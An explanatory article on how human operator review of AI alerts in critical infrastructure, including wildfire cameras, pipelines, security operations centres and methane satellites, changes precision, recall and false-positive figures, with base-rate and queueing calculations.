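# Operator review of AI alerts in critical infrastructure: what it does to accuracy and false-positive figures

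## What happens between an AI alert and an operator's decision?

Operator review is the step in an automated monitoring system where a person checks an alert before anyone acts on it. Companies and public agencies use these systems to monitor pipelines, power grids, railways, water networks and the computers that control them, because the sensors produce far more data than any staff could read. Software searches the data for events (real leaks, fires, intrusions or failing parts) and sends an alert when something resembles one. The operator who receives the alert confirms it, rejects it or asks for more evidence.

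The usual argument for human review is that it spares responders false alarms. Sonia Kastner, who runs the camera company Pano AI, says in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that a person reviews every alert because a crew in the middle of fire season has no time for false ones. Neal Driscoll, the founder of California's public camera network, says in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) that human intervention keeps the risk of false positives low. But "false positives" can refer to two different figures, and one can look very good while the other is very bad. Where in the chain the person reviews alerts also matters.

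### From sensor to dispatch

At a Pano station, two high-definition cameras on a mountaintop turn through a full circle every minute and send their pictures to the cloud, where models scan them for smoke, according to NVIDIA's *Wildfire Prevention*. A model of this sort typically scores each patch of the picture by how closely it resembles smoke, and the software raises an alert when a score exceeds a threshold. The viewer then sees a rectangle around the suspicious part of the image, according to *Smoke Detection Cameras*, a technology note from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

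Pipeline leak detection follows the same steps, using measurements instead of images. The leak-detection vendor Flowstate (2026) starts with measurements that operators already collect where fluid enters and leaves the line. Its software learns from past operation how the fluid normally behaves, models how the amount in the pipe should be changing, and estimates any imbalance and its uncertainty. It then applies a statistical test to determine whether the imbalance points to a potential leak. The test matters because ordinary operations on a gas line can produce the same signature as a leak.

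Someone has to choose the score at which the system alerts the operator. If this threshold is low enough to catch faint smoke, dust will also trigger many alerts. Raising it reduces those false alarms but misses some smoke. No threshold can eliminate both false alarms and missed smoke as long as smoke and dust can receive the same score.

Alerts that pass the threshold wait in a queue. Their order may depend on the software's severity rating or the reviewer's sense of what is normal on the system, and urgent faults may go ahead of slow ones. The reviewer then opens an alert and looks for further evidence, which varies a lot between reviews. Pano's analysts can zoom in and play a time-lapse, which gives them a better look at the same scene. A reviewer who can also listen to fire-service radio has a separate source of evidence, and can catch an error that would appear in every picture from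 that camera.

Even a perfect reviewer would add about a minute to alerts from the camera system in EPRI's *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness* (2021), a report on a pilot with two utilities. The report describes the fastest possible confirmation: one turn of the camera shows no smoke, the next turn a minute later shows some, and the vendor's review centre confirms it on the turn after that.

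After an alert is judged to be real, someone still has to decide how to respond. Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND pointed out to Pineda and Peterson that a correct detection doesn't settle whether to send help, keep watching or consider evacuation. In the pilot, the utilities' own analysts decided which confirmed incidents to escalate, for instance by lowering the permitted load on a transmission line or cutting power to a circuit.

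California's public system follows the same steps with different people. According to the television station KESQ, the cameras take an image every two minutes, and the software compares images for moving smoke. Some detections are dust or passing cloud. Those that could be a fire go into a category called anomalies, and the software notifies both dispatch centers and intelligence centers. Government Technology describes a camera alert that came in from the foothills near Auburn at 2:33 a.m. one July 6, when nobody had called 911. The state fire agency's command center in Grass Valley verified the alert and sent engines, and the crews put the fire out within an area of 30 by 30 feet.

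### Smoke cameras and a grid control room

Electric utilities in the western United States have become important buyers of these cameras, both to protect their equipment and because they can be held liable for fires that their lines start. Boise State Public Radio's *AI technology expands in the Mountain West to reduce wildfires* (2026) mentions liability as a motive for PNM and Xcel Energy.

In May 2026 Arizona Public Service, the state's largest utility, had nearly 40 working cameras and planned to have 71 by the end of summer, according to Pineda and Peterson. Xcel had installed 126 and wanted cameras in seven of its eight states by the end of the year. T&D World's *Xcel Energy's Wildfire Mitigation Proposal Targets Equipment Safety, Grid Resilience* reports that an Xcel subsidiary has also included them in a wildfire plan submitted to the Texas regulator for approval. Pano, whose customers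 include Arizona Public Service, was operating at about 700 locations in 17 states and expected to pass 1,000 soon. It charges around $50,000 a year per location, including the round-the-clock review centre. ALERTCalifornia, the public network that Driscoll founded at the University of California, San Diego, had about 1,240 cameras. Smaller buyers include the fire service in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which recently put up two.

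PacifiCorp, which serves 2.1 million electricity customers in six states, shows how such a camera connects to a grid control room. In 2023 a jury found the company negligent for leaving the power on during a 2020 windstorm, and in May 2025 it opened a monitoring center in Medford, Oregon. A staff member says in *New PacifiCorp center in Southern Oregon watches for wildfires* (Nelson, 2025) that the center's AI cameras flag signs of smoke but cannot tell a wildfire from a burning car or dust from a nearby farm. Staff work out which it is using live camera feeds, emergency responders' communications and crowd-sourced apps such as Watch Duty. Sometimes they can also see the company's own lines in the picture.

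They cannot shut off power themselves. When conditions meet the company's criteria for cutting power to a line, they notify offices in Portland and Salt Lake City, where system operators decide. In roughly its first three months, the center monitored 863 fires in Oregon, 71 of which led to emergency shutoffs. These figures are little help in judging the cameras, because the center can learn of a fire from any of its sources.

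*Safety Culture & Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (Flynn, Mansfield and Laird, 2026), PacifiCorp's slide deck for California's utility regulator, lists four steps: "Detect | Validate | Prioritize | Communicate". The control center and the fire agencies work from one shared map, which combines data from AI cameras, weather stations, outside sources, and fire-dispatch and radio traffic. The person who opens the breaker therefore works in a different city from the person who judges whether the smoke is real, and depends heavily on what that person passes on. By August 20, the company had monitored 2,537 fires in 2026, 59% more than in the same period of 2025.

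### Who may reject an alert

Organisations add human review to the alert process in at least six ways. These differ most in who can stop an alert and whether that person can find an event the software never flagged.

| Arrangement | Who may reject an alert | Can the reviewer look beyond the alerts? |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator who also runs the plant | The operator | Yes, at all plant displays, as far as other duties allow |
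| Vendor's staffed review centre | The vendor's analyst; the customer may then reject what comes through | At the vendor's own sensor data, seldom further |
| Tiered analysts in a security operations centre | The front-line analyst, then each higher tier for the alerts it receives | Yes, in whatever logs the team can open |
| Two or more independent reviewers | One alone or only all together, depending on the rule | Only if the organisation gives them more than the alert |
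| AI filter ahead of the operator | The filter, then the operator for the rest | Only if the unfiltered feed stays open |
| Automatic action with later human audit | Nobody before the action | Yes, but afterwards |

An operator who also runs the plant has the widest view. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plants, Bye (2026) counts control-room operators as part of the control loop, the set of functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time. They often read alarms as a pattern to get an overview of the plant. California's fire dispatchers are in a similar position. Staff in the state's command centers receive AI detections and also monitor the cameras themselves, according to Good Morning America's *Artificial intelligence has 'revolutionized' modern firefighting*. They can therefore notice smoke that the software missed. In both settings, though, checking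 alerts competes for attention with the rest of the job.

A vendor's review centre takes that burden away. During the EPRI pilot, Pano's centre screened out industrial smoke, geyser plumes and dust clouds before the utilities saw them. *Why Human Analysts Make AI Condition Monitoring More Reliable, Not Less* describes the procedure at Waites, a company that monitors vibration in industrial machines. When the software flags a machine, a certified analyst opens the full vibration data, compares it with the machine's history and often asks the plant's staff what has changed on the floor. The analyst then confirms, reclassifies or dismisses the alert. This is sales material, but the procedure is plausible. The customer's count of false alerts therefore includes only those the vendor passed on, and when an analyst wrongly dismisses a real fault, the customer sees no alert. Waites says its customers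 keep full access to the live data, though customers who pay for screening have little reason to check the data themselves.

Alert review is most elaborate in computer networks. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Larger centres work in tiers, with front-line analysts closing an alert or passing it up to more experienced colleagues. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven such centres. Software combines logs and alerts from many tools into an alarm, and an analyst uses knowledge of the network to judge it. Analysts can also look beyond the alarms, and 14 of the 20 survey respondents agreed that people can detect anomalies that automated systems miss, while one disagreed.

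Analysts' authority to act on a verdict depends on who employs them. An in-house analyst can ask a manager sitting nearby. An outside provider sees only the logs that the customer agrees to share, and one analyst at such a firm said that it notifies customers but has no authority to shut down communications. Several interviewees described pressure on outside analysts to report every suspicious alarm, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines, so a formal right to reject alarms can go largely unused.

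More tiers of review do not guarantee more scrutiny. When card data was stolen from the retailer Target in 2013, the company's new detection tool caught the malware and its security centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, but the team there took no action.

Target's two teams worked in sequence rather than independently. Reviewers are independent when each reaches a verdict without knowing the other's, and the organisation then needs a rule for disagreements. Either reviewer alone can reject an alert if sending a crew requires two confirmations, but not if it requires only one. California notifies both dispatch and intelligence centers about the same anomaly, which provides a second review, but the two reviews are independent only if the centers don't talk before they decide.

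A filter reverses the order, so software rejects some alerts before operators see them. The alarm-monitoring company Noonlight uses AI to remove video clips that contain no person, such as those of shadows or animals, before they reach its monitoring agents. It says this does not reduce safety, but checking that would require someone to review a sample of the discarded clips, because the agents never see them. Nuclear engineers are considering something similar for the floods of alarms that follow a disturbance. Bye suggests that AI might serve as an advisory add-on while operators continue their own analysis of the alarms. This is a much milder proposal, because advice about which alarms matter leaves the others on the screen.

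In the last arrangement, people review an action only after it is over. Pacific Power, a division of PacifiCorp, has protective equipment that shuts off a line automatically when debris or wildlife touches it, according to KQEN News Radio's *PACIFIC POWER PREPARING FOR ACTIVE WILDFIRE SEASON*. This is conventional protection that needs no AI, but it shows the tradeoff in acting before review. A spark leaves no time for a reviewer, but a false trip leaves customers without power. Flynn and colleagues report that outages under these more sensitive safety settings in the high-risk parts of PacifiCorp's California territory lasted 2.6 hours on average in 2026, down from 5.0 in 2022. An audit after an outage can only improve the settings for future events.

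Organisations tend not to let software act without an operator where an interruption would be expensive. Target's tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but the security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues say this choice is common because frequent false alarms have left most centres unwilling to let software make decisions that might disrupt the business.

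### Four outcomes and the figures built on them

Each stretch of monitored time has one of four outcomes. When an event is present, an alert from the software is a hit and no alert is a miss. When no event is present, an alert is a false alert and no alert is a correct silence.

A hypothetical system monitors 1,000,000 time windows, of which 100 contain a real event. The software detects 90% of the events and raises an alert in 0.5% of the windows without one. The figures are invented, but the scale is realistic, because 700 camera stations that each complete a panorama every minute produce 1,008,000 panoramas a day.

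| | Event present | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | about 5,000 false alerts | about 5,090 |
| No alert | 10 misses | about 994,900 correct silences | about 994,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

All the common error measures are fractions of the numbers in this table:

- **Base rate**: windows with an event, divided by all windows. Here 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
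- **Recall** (also sensitivity or hit rate): hits divided by all events. Here 90 / 100, or 90%.
- **False-positive rate**: false alerts divided by all windows without an event. Here 5,000 / 999,900, or 0.5%.
- **Precision** (also positive predictive value): hits divided by all alerts. Here 90 / 5,090, or 1.8%.
- **False-alert share**: false alerts divided by all alerts, which is one minus precision. Here 98.2%.
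- **Accuracy**: hits plus correct silences, divided by all windows. Here 994,990 / 1,000,000, or 99.5%.

So the software is 99.5% accurate on the same day that 98 of every 100 of its alerts are false. Accuracy is high because nearly all windows are empty and the software raises no alert in nearly all of them. A system that never alerts would miss every event but still score higher, at 99.99%, because 999,900 of every million windows are empty.

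"False positives" has the same double meaning. A vendor can correctly report a false-positive rate of half a percent by dividing the false alerts by the empty windows, even when an operator who divides them by all alerts finds that almost everything in the queue is false. A reviewer who sees only alerts sees only the top row of the table, not the ten misses in the row below.

The length of the window also changes the figures. If each window in the example lasts a minute, the whole set covers about 16,700 hours. If the 5,000 false alerts each fall in a different hour, switching to one-hour windows raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 30%, although the operator receives the same alerts.

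False-positive figures also depend on what counts as an event. The analysts in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues distinguish a false alarm, where nothing relevant happened, from a "benign trigger", where the software correctly detected what it was set to detect but the organisation has a legitimate reason to ignore it. One team's tool kept flagging outdated versions of Java, and many of the customers did have plenty of them. Those alerts are hits if the event is "outdated Java" but false if it is "an attack". The 99% in the paper's title comes from one analyst's estimate, and the researchers concluded that most of that 99% were benign triggers.

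### The base-rate argument

The low precision in the example comes mainly from the rarity of events. Write *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate. By Bayes' theorem,

precision = (*b* × *R*) / (*b* × *R* + (1 − *b*) × *F*).

With *b* = 0.0001, *R* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.005, this gives 0.018. An alert is 180 times as likely in a window with an event as in one without (0.9 divided by 0.005). But the odds of an event start at about 1 to 10,000, so an alert raises them only to about 1 to 56.

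Better recall would barely improve precision. If the software caught all 100 events with the same false-positive rate, precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. To make half of the alerts real at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, roughly 55 times lower. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, even when the software stays the same. If one window in a hundred held an event, precision would be 65%. On a test set in which half the examples are events, as is common in laboratory tests, it would be 99.4%. A control room can therefore learn almost nothing about the precision of its own alerts from the precision measured in such a test.

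Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still has 58% real alarms. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even when the detector catches every intrusion, and the security officer has about 100 false alarms a day to deal with. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits such a system far more than its ability to detect intrusions does.

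Axelsson said that his intrusion numbers were assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend much on them as long as events are rare. He also calculated the probability that no intrusion is occurring when there is no alert, and found it close to 1 whatever the detector's quality. In the running example this probability is 99.999%, even though the detector misses a tenth of the events.

Axelsson's terms can mislead a reader today. His "detection rate" is recall, and his "Bayesian detection rate" is precision. He defines "false alarm rate" as the false-positive rate, but elsewhere in the same article he uses a false alarm rate of 50% to mean that half of the alarms are false. In his scenario, a detector can have a false alarm rate of 50% in the second sense and about 0.002% in the first.

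Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease with time. He argued that faster computers would produce more log records and that intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same pace, so the base rate would fall. The same can happen with cameras. If a utility extends its network into areas with fewer incidents, or photographs the same hills twice as often, it adds mostly empty windows, and each one could trigger a false alert.

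## Which error figures can operator review change, and which can it not?

In the running example, the software raises 90 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones a day. Suppose operators confirm 95% of the real alerts and 4% of the false ones. About 86 real alerts and 200 false ones remain, so precision rises from 1.8% to about 30%. Recall falls from 90% to 85.5% because the operators also reject four or five real alerts.

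### Two checks in a row

Write *s* for the share of true alerts that operators confirm and *f* for the share of false alerts that they confirm. *R* and *F* are still the software's recall and false-positive rate. Responders hear of an event only if the software flags it and an operator then confirms it, and the same holds for a false alert. So

recall after review = *R* × *s*

false-positive rate after review = *F* × *f*.

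Precision is easiest to follow in odds. With *b* as the base rate,

odds that a confirmed alert is real = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *R* / *F* × *s* / *f*.

In the example, the odds are about 1 to 56 before review. Operator review multiplies them by 95/4, or about 24, which raises them to roughly 3 to 7.

| | Software alone | After review | After review by a perfect operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 85.5% | 90% |
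| Missed events | 10 | 14.5 | 10 |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Precision | 1.8% | 29.9% | 100% |
| False-alert share | 98.2% | 70.1% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.98% | 99.999% |

The operators in this example judge 96% of the alerts correctly, yet seven in ten of the alerts they confirm are false. The base rate causes this, as it did for the software. The operators wrongly confirm 4% of the 5,000 false alerts, and those 200 alerts are more than twice the number of real ones.

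Medical statisticians use the same formulas when a patient takes two tests and counts as positive only if both are positive. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) calls this the AND rule. If the tests err independently, the pair has a lower false-positive rate than either test alone, but also a lower recall. The order of the tests doesn't change these figures, but it does affect the cost of testing, as *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* points out, because the second test is needed only after a positive result on the first. Operators check about 5,090 windows a day when the software goes first, but they would have to check a million if they went first.

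Precision depends much more on *f* than on *s*. If operators confirmed every real alert (*s* = 100%), precision would rise only from 30% to 31%. If they instead halved the share of false alerts they confirm (*f*) to 2%, it would rise to 46%. Review improves precision only if *s* is larger than *f*. An operator who decided each alert by coin toss would leave precision at 1.8% and lose half of the detected events.

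A second reviewer brings a second *s* and *f* into the calculation. Suppose two operators with the same values look at every alert and make their mistakes independently. If both must confirm, about 81 real alerts and 8 false ones remain, which gives 91% precision and 81% recall. If one confirmation is enough, nearly all 90 real alerts remain along with about 390 false ones, and precision is 19%. Requiring both confirmations suits an organisation that would respond to a false alert with something very expensive, such as shutting down a pipeline, while requiring only one suits a fire service that can send a single engine to check.

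### Missed events

Neither rule raises recall above 90%, because no reviewer sees the ten events that the software missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit in medicine, where a patient missed by an insensitive first test never gets the second test, however good it is. A reviewer who sees only alerts can dismiss false ones, and can also dismiss true ones by mistake, but cannot recover an event that the software missed.

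This matters when a vendor says that its analysts recognise 95% of fires. If the vendor tested them on alerts, that figure is *s*, and the recall of the whole system could be anywhere from nearly zero to 95%. If the software flagged only 60% of fires, for example, the system's recall with the same analysts would be 57%.

Real events usually last longer than one window, so some misses counted per window are only delays when counted per fire. A fire that the software misses at 2:00 may have grown enough by 2:05 to trigger an alert, and smoke that an operator rejects may appear again in the next picture. In the first case, though, the operator still depends on the software to detect the fire.

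### Lowering the threshold

Review can raise recall indirectly. Because operators remove most false alerts, an organisation can set a lower alert threshold than it could tolerate if it sent a crew to every alert.

How much lower the alert threshold should be depends on the costs of errors and of review. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the standard formula, which sets the best threshold from the base rate and the relative costs of the two kinds of error. Without review, a false alert leads to a false response, whereas with review it leads to a short check and, in 4% of cases, a false response. If checking had no cost, the odds of a fire needed to justify an alert would fall by a factor of *s*/*f*, or about 24. If each check had a tenth of the cost of a false response, they would fall by a factor of about 7.

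The next table shows the effect of a lower threshold in the running example, assuming that the software's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for windows with an event and one for windows without, and that each review takes 30 seconds.

| Software's recall | Alerts per day | Reviewers busy at any moment | Recall after review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 5,090 | 1.8 | 85.5% | 30% |
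| 95% | about 13,600 | 4.7 | 90.3% | 14% |
| 99% | about 63,000 | 22 | 94.1% | 3.6% |

In the middle row, the whole system regains the recall lost through review. It finds 90% of events, the same share as the software alone at its original threshold, with eight times the precision. However, operators have nearly three times as many alerts to review. In the last row, recall is four percentage points higher, but review requires 22 people on duty day and night.

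The table overstates the benefit of low thresholds because it keeps *s* and *f* fixed. The real alerts that a lower threshold adds are mostly faint, and operators are also more likely to reject those. The share of alerts that are real before review also falls, from 1.8% to 0.7% in the middle row. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, an operator who weighs the odds correctly should then demand about two and a half times as much evidence before confirming, which lowers both *s* and *f*. If *s* falls from 95% to below 90%, the system finds fewer events than it did at the original threshold.

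How people respond to alarms depends on the share that are real. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, in which that share varied from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check an alarm and at most half of the alarms were real, most of them ignored a significant number. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this effect, though less reliably when participants had another task at the same time. An *s* measured at one threshold or in one season may therefore not hold in another.

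Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the automatic alarm and the human monitor as a single detection system in which both receive noisy, partly overlapping data. In their analysis, the pair's performance depended heavily on how the human monitored in response to the alarm. The usual threshold, chosen to give the alarm alone its best balance of detections and false alarms, therefore did not give the best combined performance. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

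According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Sorkin and Woods showed that a human and an alarm together may outperform the human alone only when the alarm's false-positive rate is relatively low. Their argument therefore does not by itself favour a lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, however, supported one. Student pilots flew a tracking task while an imperfect alert warned them of approaching aircraft. In one experiment, the alert caught 78% of conflicts and had a false-positive rate of 29%. In the other, a lower threshold raised these figures to 91% and 47%. The pilots complied less readily with the lower-threshold alert, but their accuracy and their flying both improved.

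I would not apply that result to a smoke camera, though, because about half of the aircraft in the experiments were on a conflicting course, and the pilots could see all the traffic, flagged or not.

Security teams tend to favour low thresholds because they consider missed attacks worse than false alerts. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the damage from a suppressed real attack as unbounded, while a false alert that gets through only takes up an analyst's time. This reasoning holds only while analysts have time to spare, because after that each extra false alert takes attention from a real one.

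An organisation can also start from the number of reviewers it has. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets two probability thresholds. The software decides alone on cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and people review the cases in between, up to a fixed limit. Varying that limit shows the best performance possible at each staffing level. If the goal is to make the most correct decisions, the method sends people the cases whose probability is closest to 50%. This is a poor goal for rare events because it counts a missed leak and a false alert as equally bad. In the running example, where the average alert has a 1.8% chance of being real, using this goal would direct reviewers away from most alerts.

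### Searching the data that raised no alert

Operators can add events only if they look at windows that the software did not flag. If they search a share *q* of those windows and recognise a share *u* of the missed events there,

recall = *R* × *s* + (1 − *R*) × *q* × *u*.

Only the second term can raise recall above *R*. It can be large in medicine, because giving everyone a second test is often affordable. Böttcher and colleagues combine two coronavirus antigen tests that detect 74.8% and 68.7% of infections. Assuming independent errors, the pair detects 92.1% of infections if one positive result is enough, but only about 51% if both must be positive.

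For a camera network, searching the unflagged windows yields much less. The ten missed events lie among 994,910 unflagged windows, or about one in 100,000. Operators who checked a random 1% of these windows would nearly triple their workload and find a missed event about once every ten days, even if they recognised every event they saw. If they also mistook one empty window in a thousand for smoke, checking every unflagged window would add about 995 false alerts a day to find at most ten fires.

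A search is worthwhile when operators learn where to look from a source other than the software. After a 911 call or a radio message, a dispatcher can check one camera out of hundreds, and the odds of finding a fire in that picture are far better than one in 100,000.

Even an operator who sees all the data may add little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most a person can gain by combining their own view of the data with a yes-or-no alert. They measured detection ability by *d′*, the distance between the average signal and the average noise in standard deviations. When the person and the alert both have a *d′* of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. When the alert's *d′* is 2 and the person's is 1, together they can reach only about 2.06, hardly better than the alert alone.

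These are upper limits, because an operator who trusts a good alert too little, or a weak one too much, can make the operator and alert system together perform worse than the better of the two would alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people made both mistakes.

### When operators and software make the same mistakes

The two-stage formulas are exact if *s* and *f* describe how operators treat this software's alerts. They can be very inaccurate if *s* and *f* come from testing operators on ordinary images, because multiplying those rates by the software's assumes that operators and software make errors independently. Both often look at the same image, and a dust plume shaped like smoke can fool both.

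Suppose operators mistake 4% of ordinary smoke-free pictures for smoke, but 20% of the smoke-free pictures that the software has already flagged. Then 1,000 false alerts remain after review instead of 200, and precision is 8% instead of 30%. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, accounts for this by adding a covariance term to the product of the two error rates. In the example, the product is only 0.0002, so a covariance of 0.0008 makes the combined error rate five times as high.

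The same overlap helps with real events. Software tends to flag the obvious fires, and operators tend to recognise them, so operators wrongly dismiss fewer of the flagged fires than their score on a random set of fires would suggest. The effect can be sizeable. Böttcher and colleagues examined nine rapid antibody tests on samples from infected people and found that pairs of tests were both positive, on average, 1.42 times as often as they would be if the tests were independent.

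Operators who do well on alerts may also do poorly on the events the software missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that, in general, when two tests tend to catch and miss the same cases, the second is more sensitive among cases the first flagged and less sensitive among those it missed. Fanshawe and colleagues give an example from bowel cancer, in which patients took the same stool test twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, counting either positive result would have raised recall to 99%, but it stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same patient. One patient is very little evidence, but the same mechanism is to be expected when a faint plume is hard for everyone to see.

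In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had participants monitor a system alongside an automatic alarm. The person and the alarm used information that was independent, partly independent or the same. The more their information overlapped, the worse they detected abnormal states together. Elvers and Elrif added that the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, and that large overlap is probably more typical of real life.

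Studying the same image for longer helps only up to a point. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI output, assumes that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the last, and that some errors may remain however long the reviewer looks. To catch those, an operator needs different evidence, such as a camera on another ridge or, on a pipeline, a pressure reading if the software used flow data.

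### Late confirmations

A correct confirmation is of little use if the fire has already reached the houses. If responders need to hear of an event within a set time, an alert that operators confirm after that counts as a miss. With *t* as the share of confirmed real alerts that meet the deadline,

timely recall = *R* × *s* × *t*.

The delay does not affect precision, because a late confirmation of a real fire still counts as correct. Precision can therefore stay steady while operators fall hours behind in reviewing alerts.

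Much of the delay comes from waiting in the queue. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses a standard model of a review team, in which cases arrive at random and several people serve one queue. If cases arrive faster than the team can review them, the queue grows without limit, but waits become long well before the team reaches capacity. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, which treats the team as a single server, the average wait is proportional to *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the team's capacity in use. That factor is 4 at 80% of capacity, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

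In the running example, two reviewers who take an average of 30 seconds per alert can handle 5,760 alerts a day. With 5,090 alerts, they are busy 88% of the time. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of just under two minutes, with fewer than 1% of alerts waiting more than ten. If a slightly lower threshold brings the total to 5,600 alerts, the software's recall rises by about half a percentage point, but the average wait rises to almost nine minutes and about 32% of alerts wait more than ten. With a ten-minute deadline, timely recall falls from about 85% to 59%. Real alerts also come in bursts, for instance on a dusty afternoon, which makes the waits even longer.

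Reviewers can shorten the queue by checking less carefully. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this is the rational response to congestion, since every minute spent on one case delays all the others. In their model, busy reviewers let more low-risk output through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. An operator would do the equivalent by dismissing unlikely alerts at a glance, which protects *t* but worsens *s*. Distrust can also cause delay. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that operators often respond slowly or not at all when few warnings are real.

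Some delay improves the operator's verdict. Wickens and Colcombe point out that the longer a pilot waits before judging a possible conflict, the more reliable the information becomes. Similarly, smoke is easier to tell from dust after the camera has made another turn. Asking for more evidence can therefore raise *s* and lower *f*, but it can also lower *t*. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the event develops, since a minute matters less for a slowly wearing bearing than for a grass fire in high wind.

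Reviewing alerts in a better order can save time without making the review less careful. Kim, Dán and Zhu (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning*, designed a system for security analysts who can investigate only a few alerts at a time and sometimes judge them wrongly. It picks the alerts whose investigation would reveal most about whether an attack is under way. An analyst's rejection of an alert lowers the estimated probability of an attack but does not rule one out, and the analyst can investigate the same alert again. In simulations, the system cut the time to detection by up to 79% compared with fixed priorities, and false detections were equally rare.

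## What do monitoring systems report before and after human review?

Measuring the effect of review requires counting the same alerts twice, once as the software raised them and once after people checked them. Organisations seldom publish both counts. The fullest figures come from satellites that look for methane leaking from oil and gas sites, coal mines and landfills. This is infrastructure monitoring, although the reviewers work for the United Nations and NASA, not for the sites' owners. The wildfire cameras that two utilities tried out in 2021 also count as infrastructure. Seismic monitoring for nuclear tests is a close analogue, because experts review a constant stream of automatic detections. The alert filters at the end of this section, from cloud computing and computer security, are also analogues.

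### Methane leaks seen from orbit

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which finds large leaks in satellite images and notifies the companies and governments responsible. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that now searches those images before the analysts do. The satellites measure reflected sunlight at many wavelengths, and a standard calculation turns this into a map of methane above the background level. Roads, solar panels, mountain ridges and dunes can look like methane on the map. Five neural networks, trained separately on the same data, mark the pixels that seem to belong to a plume, and the system averages their outputs.

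The team tested this system on 200 full scenes from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. Each scene covers about 77 by 75 km; 105 contained known plumes and 95 did not. The software found 207 plumes, missed 104 and raised 1,501 false alerts, or seven or eight per scene. Its recall was 67% and its precision about 12%. A simple threshold on the methane map found slightly more plumes (225) but raised 79,273 false alerts. A single network found 213 plumes on average, with 3,565 false alerts, so averaging five networks removed more than half of the false alerts but missed about six more plumes.

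The same software looks far more accurate on small test images, about half of which contain a plume, and 80% of the pixels it marks there belong to one. The difference is partly because this figure counts pixels and the other counts plumes. But full scenes also contain cities, rivers and mountains that were rare in the training data, and most of the false alerts come from such places.

UNEP's analysts have much more information than the software. They see wind data, maps of known facilities, high-resolution pictures of the ground, and images of the same place from earlier and later passes. The repeat images help them rule out mineral deposits that resemble methane, because a deposit stays in place while a plume changes with the wind. The analyst marks the real plumes and then deletes all other alerts in the scene with one click. At least two analysts independently verified every plume in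 the system's archive, and a third had to confirm it before UNEP notified anyone. The paper does not report how many real plumes this rule excludes.

In its first eleven months the software processed 25,024 scenes from three instruments. The results, with precision calculated from the team's counts, were:

| Instrument | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision of checked alerts | Leaks found only by analysts | Alerts not yet checked |
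|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIT | 1,990 | 12,469 | 13.8% | 707 | 81,900 |
| EnMAP | 659 | 14,066 | 4.5% | 248 | 18,507 |
| PRISMA | 202 | 2,203 | 8.4% | 121 | 12,371 |
| All three | 2,851 | 28,738 | 9.0% | 1,076 | 112,778 |

Before review, about one checked alert in eleven was real. After review, precision is 100% by definition, because the analysts' verdicts decide which alerts count as real. The 2,851 verified leaks led to 834 notifications. Leaks that did not lead to a notification remain verified, so the lower number of notifications does not mean that the third analyst rejected them.

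The 9% is probably too high. An analyst can confirm one plume without checking the rest of the scene, which leaves the false alerts there unchecked. Unchecked alerts make up 78% of all the alerts the software raised. If analysts open the most promising scenes first, the unchecked alerts will also contain a smaller share of real leaks than the checked ones.

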